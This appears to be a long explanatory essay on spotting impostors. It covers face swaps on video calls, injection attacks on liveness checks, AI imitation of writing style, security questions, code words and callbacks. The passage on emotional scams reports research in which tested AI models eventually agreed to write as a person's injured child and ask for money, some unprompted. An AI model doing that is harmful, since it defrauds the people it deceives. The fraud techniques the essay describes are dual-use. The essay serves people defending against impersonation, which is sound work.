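People are poor at spotting fake faces. The World Economic Forum's *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive* (2025) puts human accuracy on deepfakes at 55–60%, while guessing would give 50%. If people did equally well on real and fake faces, they would judge a real face to be real only about 1.2 to 1.5 times as often as a fake one. That accuracy figure is a general average and doesn't describe someone watching a colleague they see every week. The recent experiments on video calls, including those of Firc and Kohler, tested software rather than viewers, so there is little data on how often an ordinary person notices a live face swap.

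A fake face could be easier or harder to spot on a live call than in a recorded clip. On a call, the viewer can ask questions and request movements. But the face may fill only a small window, compression blurs the fine detail where face-swap errors appear, and the viewer is thinking about the conversation. An impostor can also make the picture worse on purpose and blame the connection.

### What detectors can do in 2026

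Researchers usually score a detector by its AUC, which is the chance that the detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine image. A detector that guesses at random scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

*Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest with 337 participants. Teams had to separate genuine faces from swapped or reanimated ones after the organisers damaged the images with noise, blur, compression and other faults. The organisers then retested the seven best entries on 1,000 unseen images, adding one more way of faking faces and two more kinds of damage. The winner scored 0.917. All seven did worse than on the earlier test, and the seventh-placed entry fell from 0.842 to 0.762. A modest change in the fakes can therefore make even a good detector much less accurate. The contest used still images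 and gave teams a day to process them, whereas a detector on a call must keep up with live video.

Kohler and colleagues instead tracked where callers look. In conversation, people look at the other person's face more when listening than when speaking. Software can estimate where on the screen a caller's eyes are pointing and compare that with the position of the other person's face and with whose turn it is to talk. A face swap disturbs this pattern because it redraws the eyes. The researchers recorded conversations of about 11 minutes with 47 volunteers, then made face-swapped versions of the recordings.

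Their method was right 82% of the time overall. It was right 99% of the time on swaps made from a single photograph, where the eyes tended to look lifeless when the head turned, but only 73% of the time on swaps made by the system trained on each target. If it did equally well on genuine and fake video, 73% would give a likelihood ratio of 2.7, about the same as listeners achieved with voices in the 2021 online game. Better-trained swaps would probably lower the ratio further.

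The method also needs about a minute of video before its first result, and even slight glare on glasses produced very inaccurate estimates. Kohler and colleagues warn that it might label people with a squint or unusual habits of eye contact as fakes. The method also depends on knowing where the other person's face appears on the caller's screen, which the impostor controls.

### Turn your head, cover your face

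A viewer can test whether a caller is fake by asking them to move. In 2024, the Hong Kong government advised asking the caller to turn their head up, down, left or right and watching for anything odd. This exposes a recording, as any unexpected question would. Someone using a live face swap can turn their head as asked, but the movement may visibly distort the fake face.

Firc and colleagues measured the second effect. Six volunteers recorded 108 sessions: 36 with their own faces and 72 with someone else's face swapped in live. Half the swapped sessions used a system with a pre-trained model of the target, and half used one that worked from four photographs. In each session, the volunteer held still for two seconds and then received a random series of requests, usually six. Software checked whether the volunteer completed each request in time, while a detector that had not been trained on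 output from either swap system scored the picture.

The detector scored an AUC of 0.878 on the two seconds of stillness alone and 0.988 averaged over all the movements. The complete system, which also required people to finish each movement in time, caught 70 of the 72 fakes and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions. Genuine sessions therefore passed 88.9% of the time and fakes 2.8%, so a pass had a likelihood ratio of 32 (88.9 ÷ 2.8), far higher than any in the listening tests.

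| What the person had to do | Swap trained on the target | Swap from four photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Hold still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Smile, open the mouth, raise the eyebrows | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turn or lean the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Cover an eye, the nose or the mouth with a hand | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Two at once, such as covering the mouth while turning | 0.932 | 0.867 |

The figures are the detector's AUC. With only six volunteers, most of the differences between rows could be chance. Both systems were easier to detect when the person turned their head than when they sat still, and facial expressions barely helped. The only difference that stands out from the noise is that covering the face made the photo-based swap harder to detect than sitting still did.

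That system had a feature that recognises objects in front of the face and leaves them visible, so the hand looked normal. Firc and colleagues think this explains the result, but they can't be sure because they did not run the system without the feature. An earlier experiment, with 47 people and swap software from 2022, found that covering the face was effective.

The swaps were also slower. Genuine people typically completed a request in 3.1 seconds, compared with 4.0 seconds for the trained swap and 3.6 seconds for the photo-based one. The delay was longest when people covered their faces, which was the least effective request for exposing a swap visually. Response time alone distinguished swapped sessions from genuine ones with an AUC of 0.732. The delay would be a poor guide for a human viewer, who can't tell half a second of processing from a slow connection or a moment's hesitation,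 and a faster computer would shorten it.

Some of the experiment's conditions favored the method. The volunteers came from one broad ethnic group and sat in diffuse daylight, which helps both face swaps and cameras. The researchers also excluded sessions in which someone ran out of time, without recording how many, so the true error rates could be higher or lower. Rejecting one genuine session in nine is also a problem when fakes are rare. In 1,000 sessions that included ten fakes, the system would stop nearly all the fakes but also about 110 genuine people, so about eleven in twelve of its alarms would be false.

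Each challenge works because it asks for something the swap software has had little training on, so it stops working once developers add that training. They have legitimate reasons to add it, since people who use swaps for entertainment also touch their faces. An impostor can rehearse a known challenge in private and switch systems if the first one fails, and the person setting the challenge doesn't find out that it has stopped working.

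Asking a caller to turn their head fully to the side should work as a check for longer than asking them to put a hand over their mouth. Once software learns to leave a hand visible, it can do so for any hand and any face, but drawing a particular person in profile takes information about that person's profile, which an impostor may not have. The difference should be greatest for people with few pictures online, although software that guesses a plausible profile may convince a viewer who has never studied the real one.

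Asking a caller to make a specific movement, such as touching his left ear, would still expose a recording made with better software, because a recording can't respond. The same request would have helped expose the fake finance chief at Arup.

### When an institution asks for a face

Many banks and lenders let people open accounts on their phones. The customer photographs an identity document and takes a selfie or short video. Software compares the two faces and runs a liveness check.

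An impostor can show a fake to the camera or bypass the camera. In a presentation attack, the impostor holds something up to a real camera, such as a printed photograph, a screen or a mask. The camera also records the object's reflections, edges and flatness, which a liveness check can look for. In an injection attack, the impostor's computer or phone feeds video into the app in place of the camera's picture, so those clues never arise. The swaps in Firc and colleagues' experiment all reached the checking software by injection.

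Firc and colleagues note that ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing liveness checks, covers presentation attacks but not this kind of injection. A company can therefore truthfully advertise a good result under the standard while its product remains open to injected video. Firc and colleagues also cite earlier research in which injected video got past commercial liveness services, including some advertised as asking the user to move. The natural defence is to confirm that the video comes from a genuine camera in an unmodified phone. Proof of identity then depends more on the phone and less on the face.

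Uploaded documents have a similar weakness. Software that receives a photograph of a passport can't tilt it or feel the paper, as a clerk could. If an impostor supplies both the document image and the selfie, a match between the faces shows only that the two uploads agree. The institution learns more if it can compare the selfie with a picture held by the authority that issued the document.

Criminals had beaten such checks by 2023. Hong Kong police arrested nine people when they broke up a syndicate that had used stolen identities and face-swapping software to apply for online loans between September 2022 and July 2023. The loans totalled HK$200,000. The tools have improved since. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) analysed 17 face-swapping tools and found many of them imperfect, but judged that a few could already impersonate someone in real time well enough to undermine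 remote identity checks.

How fast the problem is growing is harder to establish, because many of the growth figures come from companies that sell protection against it. Security Management's *Deepfake Identity Fraud Poised to Increase Nearly 500 Percent in 2026* (2026) reports a forecast by Shufti, an identity-checking company, of a 495% rise in a year. Shufti expects fake documents, 11.9% of the cases in 2025, to increase about fortyfold, which accounts for about 94% of the predicted rise. Wholly invented faces account for most of the rest. The forecast therefore implies almost no growth in face swaps and live video fakes, the two categories that matter most for a video call.

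Such figures also depend on what a company's software catches and on how many customers it has. In Hong Kong, a legislator cited a study that found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in early 2024. The government replied that police had received three cases of deepfake fraud since they began counting in 2023. Police miss frauds that victims don't report or don't recognise as deepfakes, so the true number is surely higher, but if it started very small, it could rise tenfold and still be small.

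### Job applicants on screen

A remote job interview is harder for an impostor than the Arup call because the interviewer asks questions for an hour, so the impostor can't use a recording. But it is easier in other ways, because the interviewer has never met the applicant and usually has only a photograph and documents that the applicant supplied. In June 2022, the FBI warned of complaints about applicants for remote jobs who used stolen identities and altered video. Some gave themselves away when their lips or a cough did not match the sound.

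A successful impostor may not need to fake the video. In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American company that trains staff to resist fraud, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean worker who used a stolen American identity. Its staff interviewed the applicant by video four times and confirmed that the face matched the photograph on the application. That photograph was a stock picture altered with AI. The background check found no problems because the stolen identity belonged to a real person.

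KnowBe4 discovered that it had hired an impostor after it shipped the new employee a laptop and its security software detected malware loading onto the machine. Asking the applicant to turn their head on the video call would not have helped if the face was the worker's own. Such an applicant passes every liveness test, because the face is real but belongs to someone with a different name. Some employers now meet candidates in person, which rules out swapped video, but someone still has to check the documents.

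## Recognising someone's writing

A written message gives the reader less to judge than a call does, only the words and the account they came from. People check the words, usually without noticing. If a colleague who opens every note with "hiya" and skips capital letters suddenly writes "Dear Ms Patel", the note seems wrong before the reader has worked out why. An impostor with a few old messages can copy such habits by hand and take as long as necessary over each reply.

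Murderers have impersonated their victims in writing to hide the death. Zeng and Nini (2026) describe one case in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*. Jamie Starbuck killed his wife Debbie on a trip around the world, then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. Forensic linguists later showed that he used them for a different grammatical purpose than she did, but some recipients had believed the emails for a time.

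### What readers notice and what software measures

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) studied how people recognise a friend's writing by having ten groups of three friends play a text-chat game. One player chatted with the other two under false names and had to say which was a particular friend and which was impersonating that friend. The players later explained that they had looked at style, such as punctuation and emojis, as well as personality and facts about the person's life. Of the 12 kinds of clue identified in the study, most groups relied on the same four: word choice, spelling and emoji habits, how organised the person seemed, and how sociable they seemed. Few groups paid attention to how quickly the person replied.

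Authorship-verification software, which estimates whether the same person wrote two texts, uses patterns that readers hardly notice. Some methods replace nouns, verbs and other topic words with grammatical labels, leaving punctuation and small words such as "of" and "but", then calculate whether the resulting pattern is more probable given the known author's habits or those of other writers. Another method counts the short strings of characters that two texts share, which picks up stock phrases. A third uses a neural network trained on many authors' work to place texts by one person close together and texts by different people far apart. If a disputed message lands far from the known ones, the software treats it as someone else's writing.

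### Imitations tested on software

Studies of whether language models can fool this software seem to contradict each other. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave six models five writing samples from each of about 400 ordinary people, along with a summary of something else that person had written, and asked the models to write the summarised piece in the same style. Their software accepted 17–21% of the imitated blog posts and 50–66% of the forum posts as the person's own, but about 96% of the emails and 95–97% of the news articles.

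The email figure is less alarming than it looks, because much of the match probably came from content that both emails shared. When four of the models wrote from the summary alone, without seeing any of the person's writing, the software still accepted about 85% of their emails. On blogs, where personal style varies more, seeing samples of the person's writing roughly doubled the models' acceptance rate, but it stayed low.

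Zeng and Nini designed a test that was harder to pass on content alone. They had GPT-4o rewrite the same source text in the style of many people, using real emails, text messages and tweets as samples, and scored the results with six verification methods, three of which ignored topic words. Most scores indicated that someone other than the person being imitated had written the text. Elaborate instructions, including a procedure in which the model drafted several plans and voted on them, worked no better than a single sentence. The scores were least conclusive for emails. The imitations failed partly because GPT-4o used a wider vocabulary than the people it was copying, who repeated themselves more.

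More deliberate attacks do better. In *Masks and Mimicry*, Alperin, Leekha and colleagues (2025) adapted small, freely available models to five fan fiction writers, using four to eight stories by each, and tested the results on one verification program. The highest success rate they reported was 78%, for one writer. In their first experiment, the rate ranged from 11% to 77%, depending on the writer and the method.

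People could beat verification software before language models existed. In *Practical Attacks Against Authorship Recognition Techniques* (2009), volunteers with no training in linguistics spent 30 to 40 minutes imitating another writer and succeeded 68–91% of the time, depending on the recognition technique.

*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) is the broadest comparison of newer models. It tested six in December 2025 and January 2026, using Amazon product reviews by 100 people chosen for their very consistent writing styles. A model received three reviews by one person and wrote a new one of 600–900 words about a kind of product the samples didn't cover. The models did this with both a short instruction and a detailed one that forbade copying, producing 2,400 reviews in all. Software, with no human readers involved, measured how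 far each review was from the samples and counted it as a success if it fell within the distance typical of two genuine reviews by the same person.

| Model | Accepted, short instruction | Accepted, detailed instruction | Sentences copied word for word despite the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29% | 36% | 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 3% | 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3% | 0% | 2 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 0% | 47 |
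| GPT 5.2 | 0% | 0% | 3 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0% | 0% | 1 |

Gemini succeeded largely by copying. The researchers found only 58 identical sentences across all 100 people when they compared one half of each person's genuine reviews with the other half. An analyst who has the original texts can therefore spot copying on Gemini's scale. This may not matter to an impostor, since a recipient is unlikely to search old messages for a repeated phrase and may find it reassuringly familiar.

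Newer models therefore make only a small difference. OpenAI's two models, both more recent than the GPT-4o that Zeng and Nini tested, never fooled the software, even though choosing consistent writers helped the models. For five of the six models, people whose own reviews closely resembled one another were easier to imitate, while having an unusual style made no reliable difference. However, Gupta and Ishihara tested only models given three writing samples and an instruction. They left out training a model on one person's writing because they expected most criminals to choose something easier.

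### When friends are the judges

Training an AI system on a person's messages makes a large difference to how well it can pass for that person among people who know them. In *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), 114 people chatted by text for three minutes at a time, either with someone they knew or with an AI system imitating that person, and then said which it was. The systems imitated 12 people in all. Every AI system in the table could also look up facts from the person's past messages.

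| Who was typing | Judged to be the real person | Likelihood ratio for "it's really them" |
|---|---|---|
| The real person | 70.5% | – |
| GPT-4o, shown a sample chat | 5.4% | 13 |
| o1, shown a sample chat | 12.5% | 5.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shown a sample chat | 25.0% | 2.8 |
| Small model trained on 500 examples | 25.4% | 2.8 |
| Small model trained on the full message history | 44.4% | 1.6 |

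The models that worked from a sample chat were recognisable because their messages were too polished and too enthusiastic. Training corrected the tone, though the trained models sometimes changed the subject abruptly. The computing cost less than $5. At a ratio of 1.6, a friend's conviction that the messages sound right provides about as little evidence as a human-sounding voice does against commercial voice clones. The judges, who expected fakes, also mistook the real person for an AI in nearly three conversations out of ten.

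People who texted the person often were more likely to spot the fakes. Close friends and siblings who rarely texted the person struggled, so a mother who mostly phones her son may hardly know his texting style, even if she knows his voice very well.

Wellyanto and colleagues' game suggests that recognising a friend by text is hard even without AI. Players picked the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds, which could easily be chance, and those who chose wrongly were still 72% confident on average. The researchers then built an AI imitation of the lead author from about 434,000 messages spanning ten years of his conversations, a personality test and a short autobiography. Twenty men who had known him for two to 13 years played. Choosing between the AI and the real man, they picked the real man in 13 of 20 rounds. Choosing between the AI and another friend imitating him, they picked the AI in 7 of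 10. These results could also be chance.

The AI's mistakes are more informative than its score. It overused his emojis, repeated "Yo bruh" in the same format and did not answer back when a friend called him incompetent. Another friend recognised the real man because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had held a bachelor party. The AI saw the same exchange but did not take up the subject. The game's rules forbade direct personal questions, so the friends could not test for such memories.

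A reader who has never corresponded with the supposed sender has no such clues. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had seven acquaintances of a volunteer and five strangers rank six possible replies to each of 60 questions. The volunteer had written one reply, and AI systems built from the volunteer's messages had written the other five. The acquaintances put the genuine reply first most often. The strangers, who had only a basic profile, preferred one AI system's replies to the real ones. The study covered only one volunteer, but knowing the person seems to help with voices too.

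All three studies used models from 2024, so they probably understate what current ones can do.

### Why the software does not protect readers

The software needs far more text than most messages contain. Alperin and colleagues used passages of about 250 words or word fragments, the minimum identified by earlier research, and Gupta and Ishihara used reviews of about 700 words. Messages in the friends' game averaged seven words. A message like "Can you pay this before lunch?" gives software or a friend little evidence of who wrote it, and an impostor can keep every message that short.

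Readers are also thinking about the request. A finance clerk who gets an urgent email from the boss is thinking about whether the money will arrive in time rather than how often the boss uses "but". Gupta and Ishihara point out that an imitation can fail the software's test and still mislead a person, because recipients may not look closely at style.

The software studies also gave the imitators limited material. A criminal who has broken into a mailbox can read everything the owner ever sent to the person they plan to deceive, including greetings, private jokes and any unfinished discussion about an invoice. They can reply in the existing thread from the real address. In Guo and colleagues' automated tests, imitations became more accurate as the system drew on more message history, up to about eight years, after which accuracy levelled off.

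A company could in principle run verification software on its incoming mail, but false alarms would be a problem. Wang and colleagues' software was right about 89% of the time on pairs of emails written by people. If it made mistakes equally often on same-author and different-author pairs, it would wrongly flag about 1,100 of every 10,000 genuine emails. Forensic analysts can tolerate such uncertainty because they examine a few disputed texts afterwards, alongside other evidence.

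### Good spelling is no longer reassuring

For years, people learned to spot fraudulent emails by their bad grammar, odd greetings and wrong level of formality. These signs worked because many fraudsters wrote in a second language and sent the same text to everyone. A language model writes fluently whatever the fraudster's first language, and it can adjust the tone for each reader. According to Gupta and Ishihara, Europol warned in 2023 that criminals could use such models for phishing and to imitate how particular people or groups write. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* put the cost of a personalised email at less than half a cent.

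Suppose that one genuine message in ten contains clumsy language, and six fraudulent ones in ten do. Clumsy language is then six times as common in fraudulent messages as in genuine ones. If AI reduces the fraudsters' share to one in twenty, clumsy language becomes twice as common in genuine messages, and anyone who still treats it as a sign of fraud will tend to suspect the wrong people. Good writing, which used to be about twice as common in genuine messages, becomes almost equally common in both and is little help in telling them apart.

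GPT-4o's polished writing gave it away when it imitated somebody's friend, but that polish is an advantage when it poses as a bank or a personnel department, because readers expect those to sound formal. Models can also write emotional scams. Every model that Shi and colleagues tested eventually agreed to write as a particular person and ask for money under false pretences, although many refused when asked directly. In one example, Claude wrote to a mother as her injured child, mentioned the car that the parents had recently helped to buy, and asked for help with medical bills of more than $2,000. Once the researchers had given them the name of a payment account, some models asked for money without being told to.

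### Genuine messages that sound like someone else

Honest people also use chatbots to tidy their emails, and the result may no longer sound like them. Wang and colleagues warn that such drafting tends towards a generic style that others may flag as AI-written. When Alperin and colleagues asked a model simply to paraphrase texts, their software no longer recognised the true author of 23% of fan-fiction passages and 90% of collections of tweets. Light editing, such as correcting grammar, should do less damage because it changes the text less.

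Readers can often tell when AI helped write a message. In an experiment in *Represented but misread* (2026), people distinguished AI-written chat messages from students' own with an AUC of 0.82, well above chance. But if the real sender also uses AI, noticing this does little to show who sent the message.

Suppose 5% of a manager's messages sound unlike her, compared with 50% of an impostor's. An impostor's message is then ten times as likely as hers to sound odd. If she starts using AI to polish her emails and 40% of them now sound unlike her, an impostor's message is only 1.25 times as likely to sound odd. A familiar style also becomes weaker evidence that she wrote a message, because only 60% of her messages now have it, compared with 50% of the impostor's. Once her colleagues get used to the polished emails, an impostor can use the chatbot's ordinary style instead of imitating hers.

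Some software now goes beyond editing, such as a plugin that OpenAI released in August 2026, which Wellyanto and colleagues describe. It lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages. A genuine text may therefore come from a model that has read years of the conversation, the same material an impostor would want in order to imitate the sender well. The message is authentic if the sender approved it, even if little of the wording is theirs. To tell whether they did, the reader has to find out who controls the account, because the style won't show it.

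## Asking what only the real person would know

Someone who no longer trusts a voice, a face or a writing style can still ask a question. An impostor who copies a chief executive's voice does not gain the executive's memories, so they have to find the answer elsewhere, and how hard that is depends on the question. A bank may ask for a date of birth, which is on record in dozens of files. A wife may ask her husband what they ate last Sunday, a shared memory that perhaps neither of them wrote down. A father may ask for the family code word, a secret agreed in advance for this purpose.

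### Facts on record

Webmail services made security questions familiar. In the late 2000s, AOL, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo all relied on them to reset forgotten passwords. In 2008, when Sarah Palin was running for US vice president, someone broke into her Yahoo account by answering when she was born and where she met her husband. *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery*, by Bonneau, Bursztein and colleagues, uses the case as an example of a targeted attack.

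The questions were weak even for people who were not in the news. In *It's no secret*, Schechter, Brush and Egelman (2009) had volunteers answer the four services' questions, then asked people the volunteers knew to guess the answers. Acquaintances whom the volunteers would not have trusted with a password guessed 17% of them. Trying the five most popular answers to each question was enough to guess 13%, though the volunteers lived in the same area, which made their answers more alike. The volunteers themselves forgot 20% of their answers within six months.

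In *New Research*, Bursztein and Caron (2015) describe Google's analysis of hundreds of millions of answers. A single guess, "pizza", had a 19.7% chance of matching an English speaker's favourite food, and ten guesses had a 39% chance of finding a Korean speaker's city of birth. Some users had given false answers for safety, but they tended to pick the same ones, which made guessing easier. 40% of English-speaking users in the US could not recall their answers when they needed them. Some answers also go out of date. Help Net Security's *Account recovery via secret questions is a bad idea* reports that people's success in giving their favourite food fell from 74% after a month to 47% after a year.

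Asking two questions seems an obvious remedy. Google never tried this, but it worked out what would happen, and the likelihood ratios can be calculated from its figures.

| Question | Genuine users who recall the answer | Impostors who guess it in ten tries | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| City of birth | 79% | 6.9% | 11 |
| Father's middle name | 74% | 14.6% | 5 |
| Both | 59% | 1% | 59 |

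The 1% in the last row is 6.9% multiplied by 14.6%, which is right only if the impostor knows nothing about the customer and the two guesses are unrelated. But an impostor may have a file on the customer, and a file that gives the city of birth may well give the father's name too. If it does, the second question does almost nothing to stop that impostor, and it still locks out another 20 genuine customers in every 100.

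NIST accepted security questions until the 2017 revision of its guidelines. NIST (2022) explained that attackers can easily discover many of the answers and that many questions have few possible answers. The 2017 revision still allowed institutions restricted use of questions about a person's records when first establishing who someone was. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) now bars providers from using knowledge to verify identity, though they may use it as one signal in managing fraud. David Temoshok of NIST told PYMNTS, a payments news site, that data breaches had made the underlying information "pretty much publicly available". The guidelines apply to US federal agencies, so a private bank can still ask for a mother's maiden name.

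AI has made this old weakness much cheaper to exploit. *Social-HUMINT* (Casoria and Romano, 2026) describes a system of language models that builds a profile of a person from their LinkedIn and Facebook pages. When 14 volunteers checked their profiles, about 98% of the items were right, and the system had missed about 3% of what it should have found. For names, dates and places of birth, and home towns, it returned 44 correct items and four wrong ones. Each profile took about eight and a half minutes and cost 14 to 18 cents. The accuracy figures measure how well the system reads what people have posted, so someone who posts little is less exposed than the figures suggest.

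A pet's name used to be protected because finding out a million of them cost more than they were worth. At 16 cents each, a million profiles would cost $160,000, which a criminal could recover by stealing $1,600 from one person in 10,000. Social networks ban accounts that collect data in bulk, so a million profiles would be harder to get than a hundred. Other systems gather contact details in the same way. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes one that found email addresses with 95.9% accuracy and phone numbers with 71.4%.

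An impostor could use a model to make better guesses at facts that aren't online. Carlini and colleagues suggest that a model could work out the likeliest answers for someone of a particular age, name and set of hobbies, instead of trying the most common answers overall, but they did not measure how well this works. People also give facts away. In AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026), 24% of US adults said that scammers had tricked them into giving personal information. AARP's *4 in 10 Older Americans Have Lost Money to Fraud* (2026) reports that about half of adults take online quizzes or download free apps on social media, and warns that their responses may match their security answers.

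*LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (2026) proposes reviving knowledge checks with questions that a language model writes from a customer's purchases or personal documents. A list of stolen answers would not help an impostor with new questions, and the institution could change the questions at any time. But the customer has to remember details such as buying a lamp in March, and an impostor who has broken into the customer's email can read the receipt.

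Facts on record can also mislead you when a caller recites them, because knowing your address and account number shows only that the caller has seen your records. A participant in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* described criminals who used details from data breaches to seem legitimate when they tried to get money from her boyfriend through Apple Pay.

### Shared memories

The best-known case of a personal question exposing an impersonator happened at Ferrari in July 2024. *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024) draws on WhatsApp messages that Bloomberg saw and on unnamed people familiar with the episode. Ferrari declined to comment. An executive received messages, apparently from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, about a big acquisition and a non-disclosure agreement to sign. They came from an unfamiliar number with an unfamiliar profile picture.

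On the phone call that followed, the voice had Vigna's southern Italian accent. The caller said he was using a different phone because the deal was confidential, and that the deal required a currency hedge. The executive began to notice that the intonation was slightly mechanical. He said he needed to identify the caller and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the call ended abruptly.

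It was a good question because a leaked database was unlikely to include a conversation from a few days before, the caller had no reason to prepare for it, and a book title is very hard to guess. But the executive asked it only after the number, the picture and the voice had made him suspicious, and someone who suspected nothing wouldn't have asked. The case also doesn't show how often such questions work, because a victim who accepted a plausible excuse might never learn that there was anything to report.

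Sometimes an impostor gets a personal fact wrong before anyone asks a question. TechRadar's *‘It 100% sounded just like her’* (2026) quotes a man who got a call in his wife's voice asking for a credit card to pay for gas. His wife was at home with him, and she drives a Tesla. He wrote that he would otherwise have fallen for it.

Asking what only the real person would know requires a shared past, so a businessman who has barely met a minister can't use this check. In early 2025, fraudsters imitated the Italian defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and asked leading businessmen to help pay ransoms for Italians held abroad. According to The Star's *Italian elite targeted by scammers using AI voice impersonation*, Massimo Moratti, the former owner of the football club Inter Milan, confirmed that he had sent money.

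Shared memories are a weaker identity check mainly because they leave written traces. A couple may arrange Sunday dinner by text, pay by card and post a photograph of the food. Anyone who gets into either person's accounts can search for where they ate, and software can do it during the call. The systems that Shi and colleagues used to imitate people's texting could already look up facts in old messages. Some answers are in public posts, which an impersonator can read without getting into an account. Casoria and Romano's system also described the recent activities of volunteers, who rated its accuracy at 4.79 out of 5. It is therefore safer to ask about something said in the car on the way to dinner than about the restaurant.

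The questioner can give the answer away as well. An impostor can guess the answer to "Did we go to Rome last summer?" half the time, and correcting a wrong answer with "No, it was the Thai place, remember?" supplies the right one for the next attempt. NIST's 2025 guidelines require identity providers to stop failed applicants from working out which of their details were correct. The same rule makes sense at home, where it means asking open questions and not correcting wrong answers.

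Excuses weaken the check even more, because real people forget things too. Suppose that real relatives answer correctly 80% of the time and otherwise say they can't think straight, while impostors answer correctly 5% of the time and otherwise make the same excuse. If the questioner accepts only a correct answer, the likelihood ratio is 16 (80 ÷ 5). If she also accepts half the excuses, real relatives pass 90% of the time and impostors 52.5%, so the ratio falls to 1.7, which is no better than judging whether a voice sounds human. An impostor who claims to have been in a car crash has a ready-made excuse, and a frightened parent is likely to accept it.

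These percentages are invented, because there seem to be no published measurements of how often the real person or an impostor passes a question about a shared memory. The nearest evidence is that acquaintances guessed 17% of security answers. This suggests caution about impostors who know the family, such as a former partner, who may remember last summer as well as anyone.

### Code words

The chance of guessing a code word is simple to calculate:

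chance of success = number of guesses ÷ number of equally likely words

This holds only if the words are equally likely, so the family has to choose at random. The table compares three choices, assuming one guess per call and the 2024 phone-scam study's estimate of 39 cents per automated call.

| How the family chose its word | Chance that one guess is right | Cost of calls per correct guess |
|---|---|---|
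| Its favourite food | About 1 in 5 | $2 |
| One random word from a list of 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 | $780 |
| Two random words from the same list | 1 in 4 million | $1.56 million |

If a correct word always brought in $2,000, a caller who knew the word list could still profit by guessing against families with a single random word. Two random words would make that unprofitable. They would also be harder to guess than the minimum NIST sets for look-up secrets, which are codes a person reads from a printed or stored list. That minimum is six random digits, or one chance in a million. NIST also requires a limit on failed attempts.

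NIST also requires that each look-up secret work only once. A family word is meant to be reused, but saying it reveals it to everyone on the line and to anyone who hears a recording. A cryptographic key avoids this problem because the device never has to reveal the key. An impostor can also get the word by asking for it. A caller using the mother's voice could persuade the daughter to say it "just to be safe", then ring the mother and pose as the daughter.

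Leaks matter far more than lucky guesses. Suppose real relatives remember the family's secret word 80% of the time, and an impostor gets one guess at a word chosen randomly from 2,000. A real relative is then 1,600 times as likely as an impostor to give the right word. If just 1% of impostors have learned the word, that ratio drops to about 76, and adding a second word raises it only to 80. An impostor with a recording of the word passes every time, while the real daughter still forgets it one time in five. The ratio is then 0.8, so hearing the right word is slight evidence that the caller is fake, and the family has no way of knowing this.

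The risk of a code word leaking grows with the number of people who know it. If each person has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, a family of four has about a 4% chance of a leak, and a finance department of 50 has about a 39% chance. A company that wants to use code words would do better to give each pair of people their own.

Advice to set up a code word is now common. According to TrustWord, a website about AI scams, the FBI, the US Federal Trade Commission and Europol all recommend one. A 2026 campaign on StaySafeOnline, the website of the US non-profit National Cybersecurity Alliance, advises families to avoid birthdays and pet names, choose a different word for each group, share it securely and never online, practise using it, and also call back on a trusted number. This advice covers guessing and theft well, but families still reuse the same word.

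Good figures on how many families have a code word are hard to find. AARP's 2026 survey of 1,696 adults asked about many precautions, but its published summary gives no figure for code words. About 65% of respondents did not use a different password for every account, which experts have recommended for many years, so probably few families have a code word. There is also no good evidence on how many families would remember the word in an emergency. As a rough guide, people forgot a fifth of their answers to security questions within six months, even though most were facts about their own lives. An arbitrary word that a family has not used for months could easily be harder to recall.

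Remembering a code word doesn't help if nobody asks for it, and a parent who hears a child crying for help may think only about the emergency. Rehearsal should make parents more likely to ask. In The Spokesman-Review's *Should you have a family ‘safe word’ against AI voice-spoofing scams?*, Dan Woods, a security executive and former law enforcement officer who calls himself "a little over the top" about safety, describes practising a code word with his daughters.

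### Which answers will stay secret

An impostor can already answer questions about facts on record with a little research, so a correct answer is almost no evidence of identity. A wrong answer is still a reason to stop, so institutions can keep the questions to catch careless impostors, as long as they don't accept a correct answer as proof by itself.

Questions about shared memories should become less reliable more slowly, as people put more of their lives into searchable accounts and give AI assistants access to them. Open questions about moments nobody recorded will last longest, provided the person asking doesn't accept excuses for not answering. They suit close relatives and colleagues who meet often, and they need no preparation.

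A random code word is the only one of these checks that better AI does not directly weaken, since even the most capable model has the same one in 2,000 chance of guessing it as anyone else. It could last indefinitely in a family that chooses it at random, shares it in person, replaces it after every use and remembers to ask for it, but few families are likely to keep all of that up. For most, a question about an unrecorded moment is probably more dependable, with a code word as a useful extra. A wrong answer to either does not prove that the caller is an impostor, because a real relative in trouble may have forgotten, so it is safer to hang up and ring the relative's own number.

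## Calling back and confirming through a second channel

Calling back tests who controls a phone number, so it doesn't matter how well the original caller imitated someone's voice. When a worried father hangs up and rings his daughter's own number, the network connects him to whichever phone currently holds that number. If that phone is hers, she answers and tells him she is fine. Better speech or video software doesn't give an impostor control of her number.

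The likelihood ratio can therefore be very high. Suppose the daughter answers her phone 70% of the time, and the impostor has taken over her number in 1 of 1,000 cases. An answer from her phone is then 700 times as likely if the request is genuine as if it is fake. These figures are invented, but even if impostors controlled the number in 1 of 50 cases, the ratio would be 35, far higher than any listeners achieved by judging voices.

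### Where a callback can go wrong

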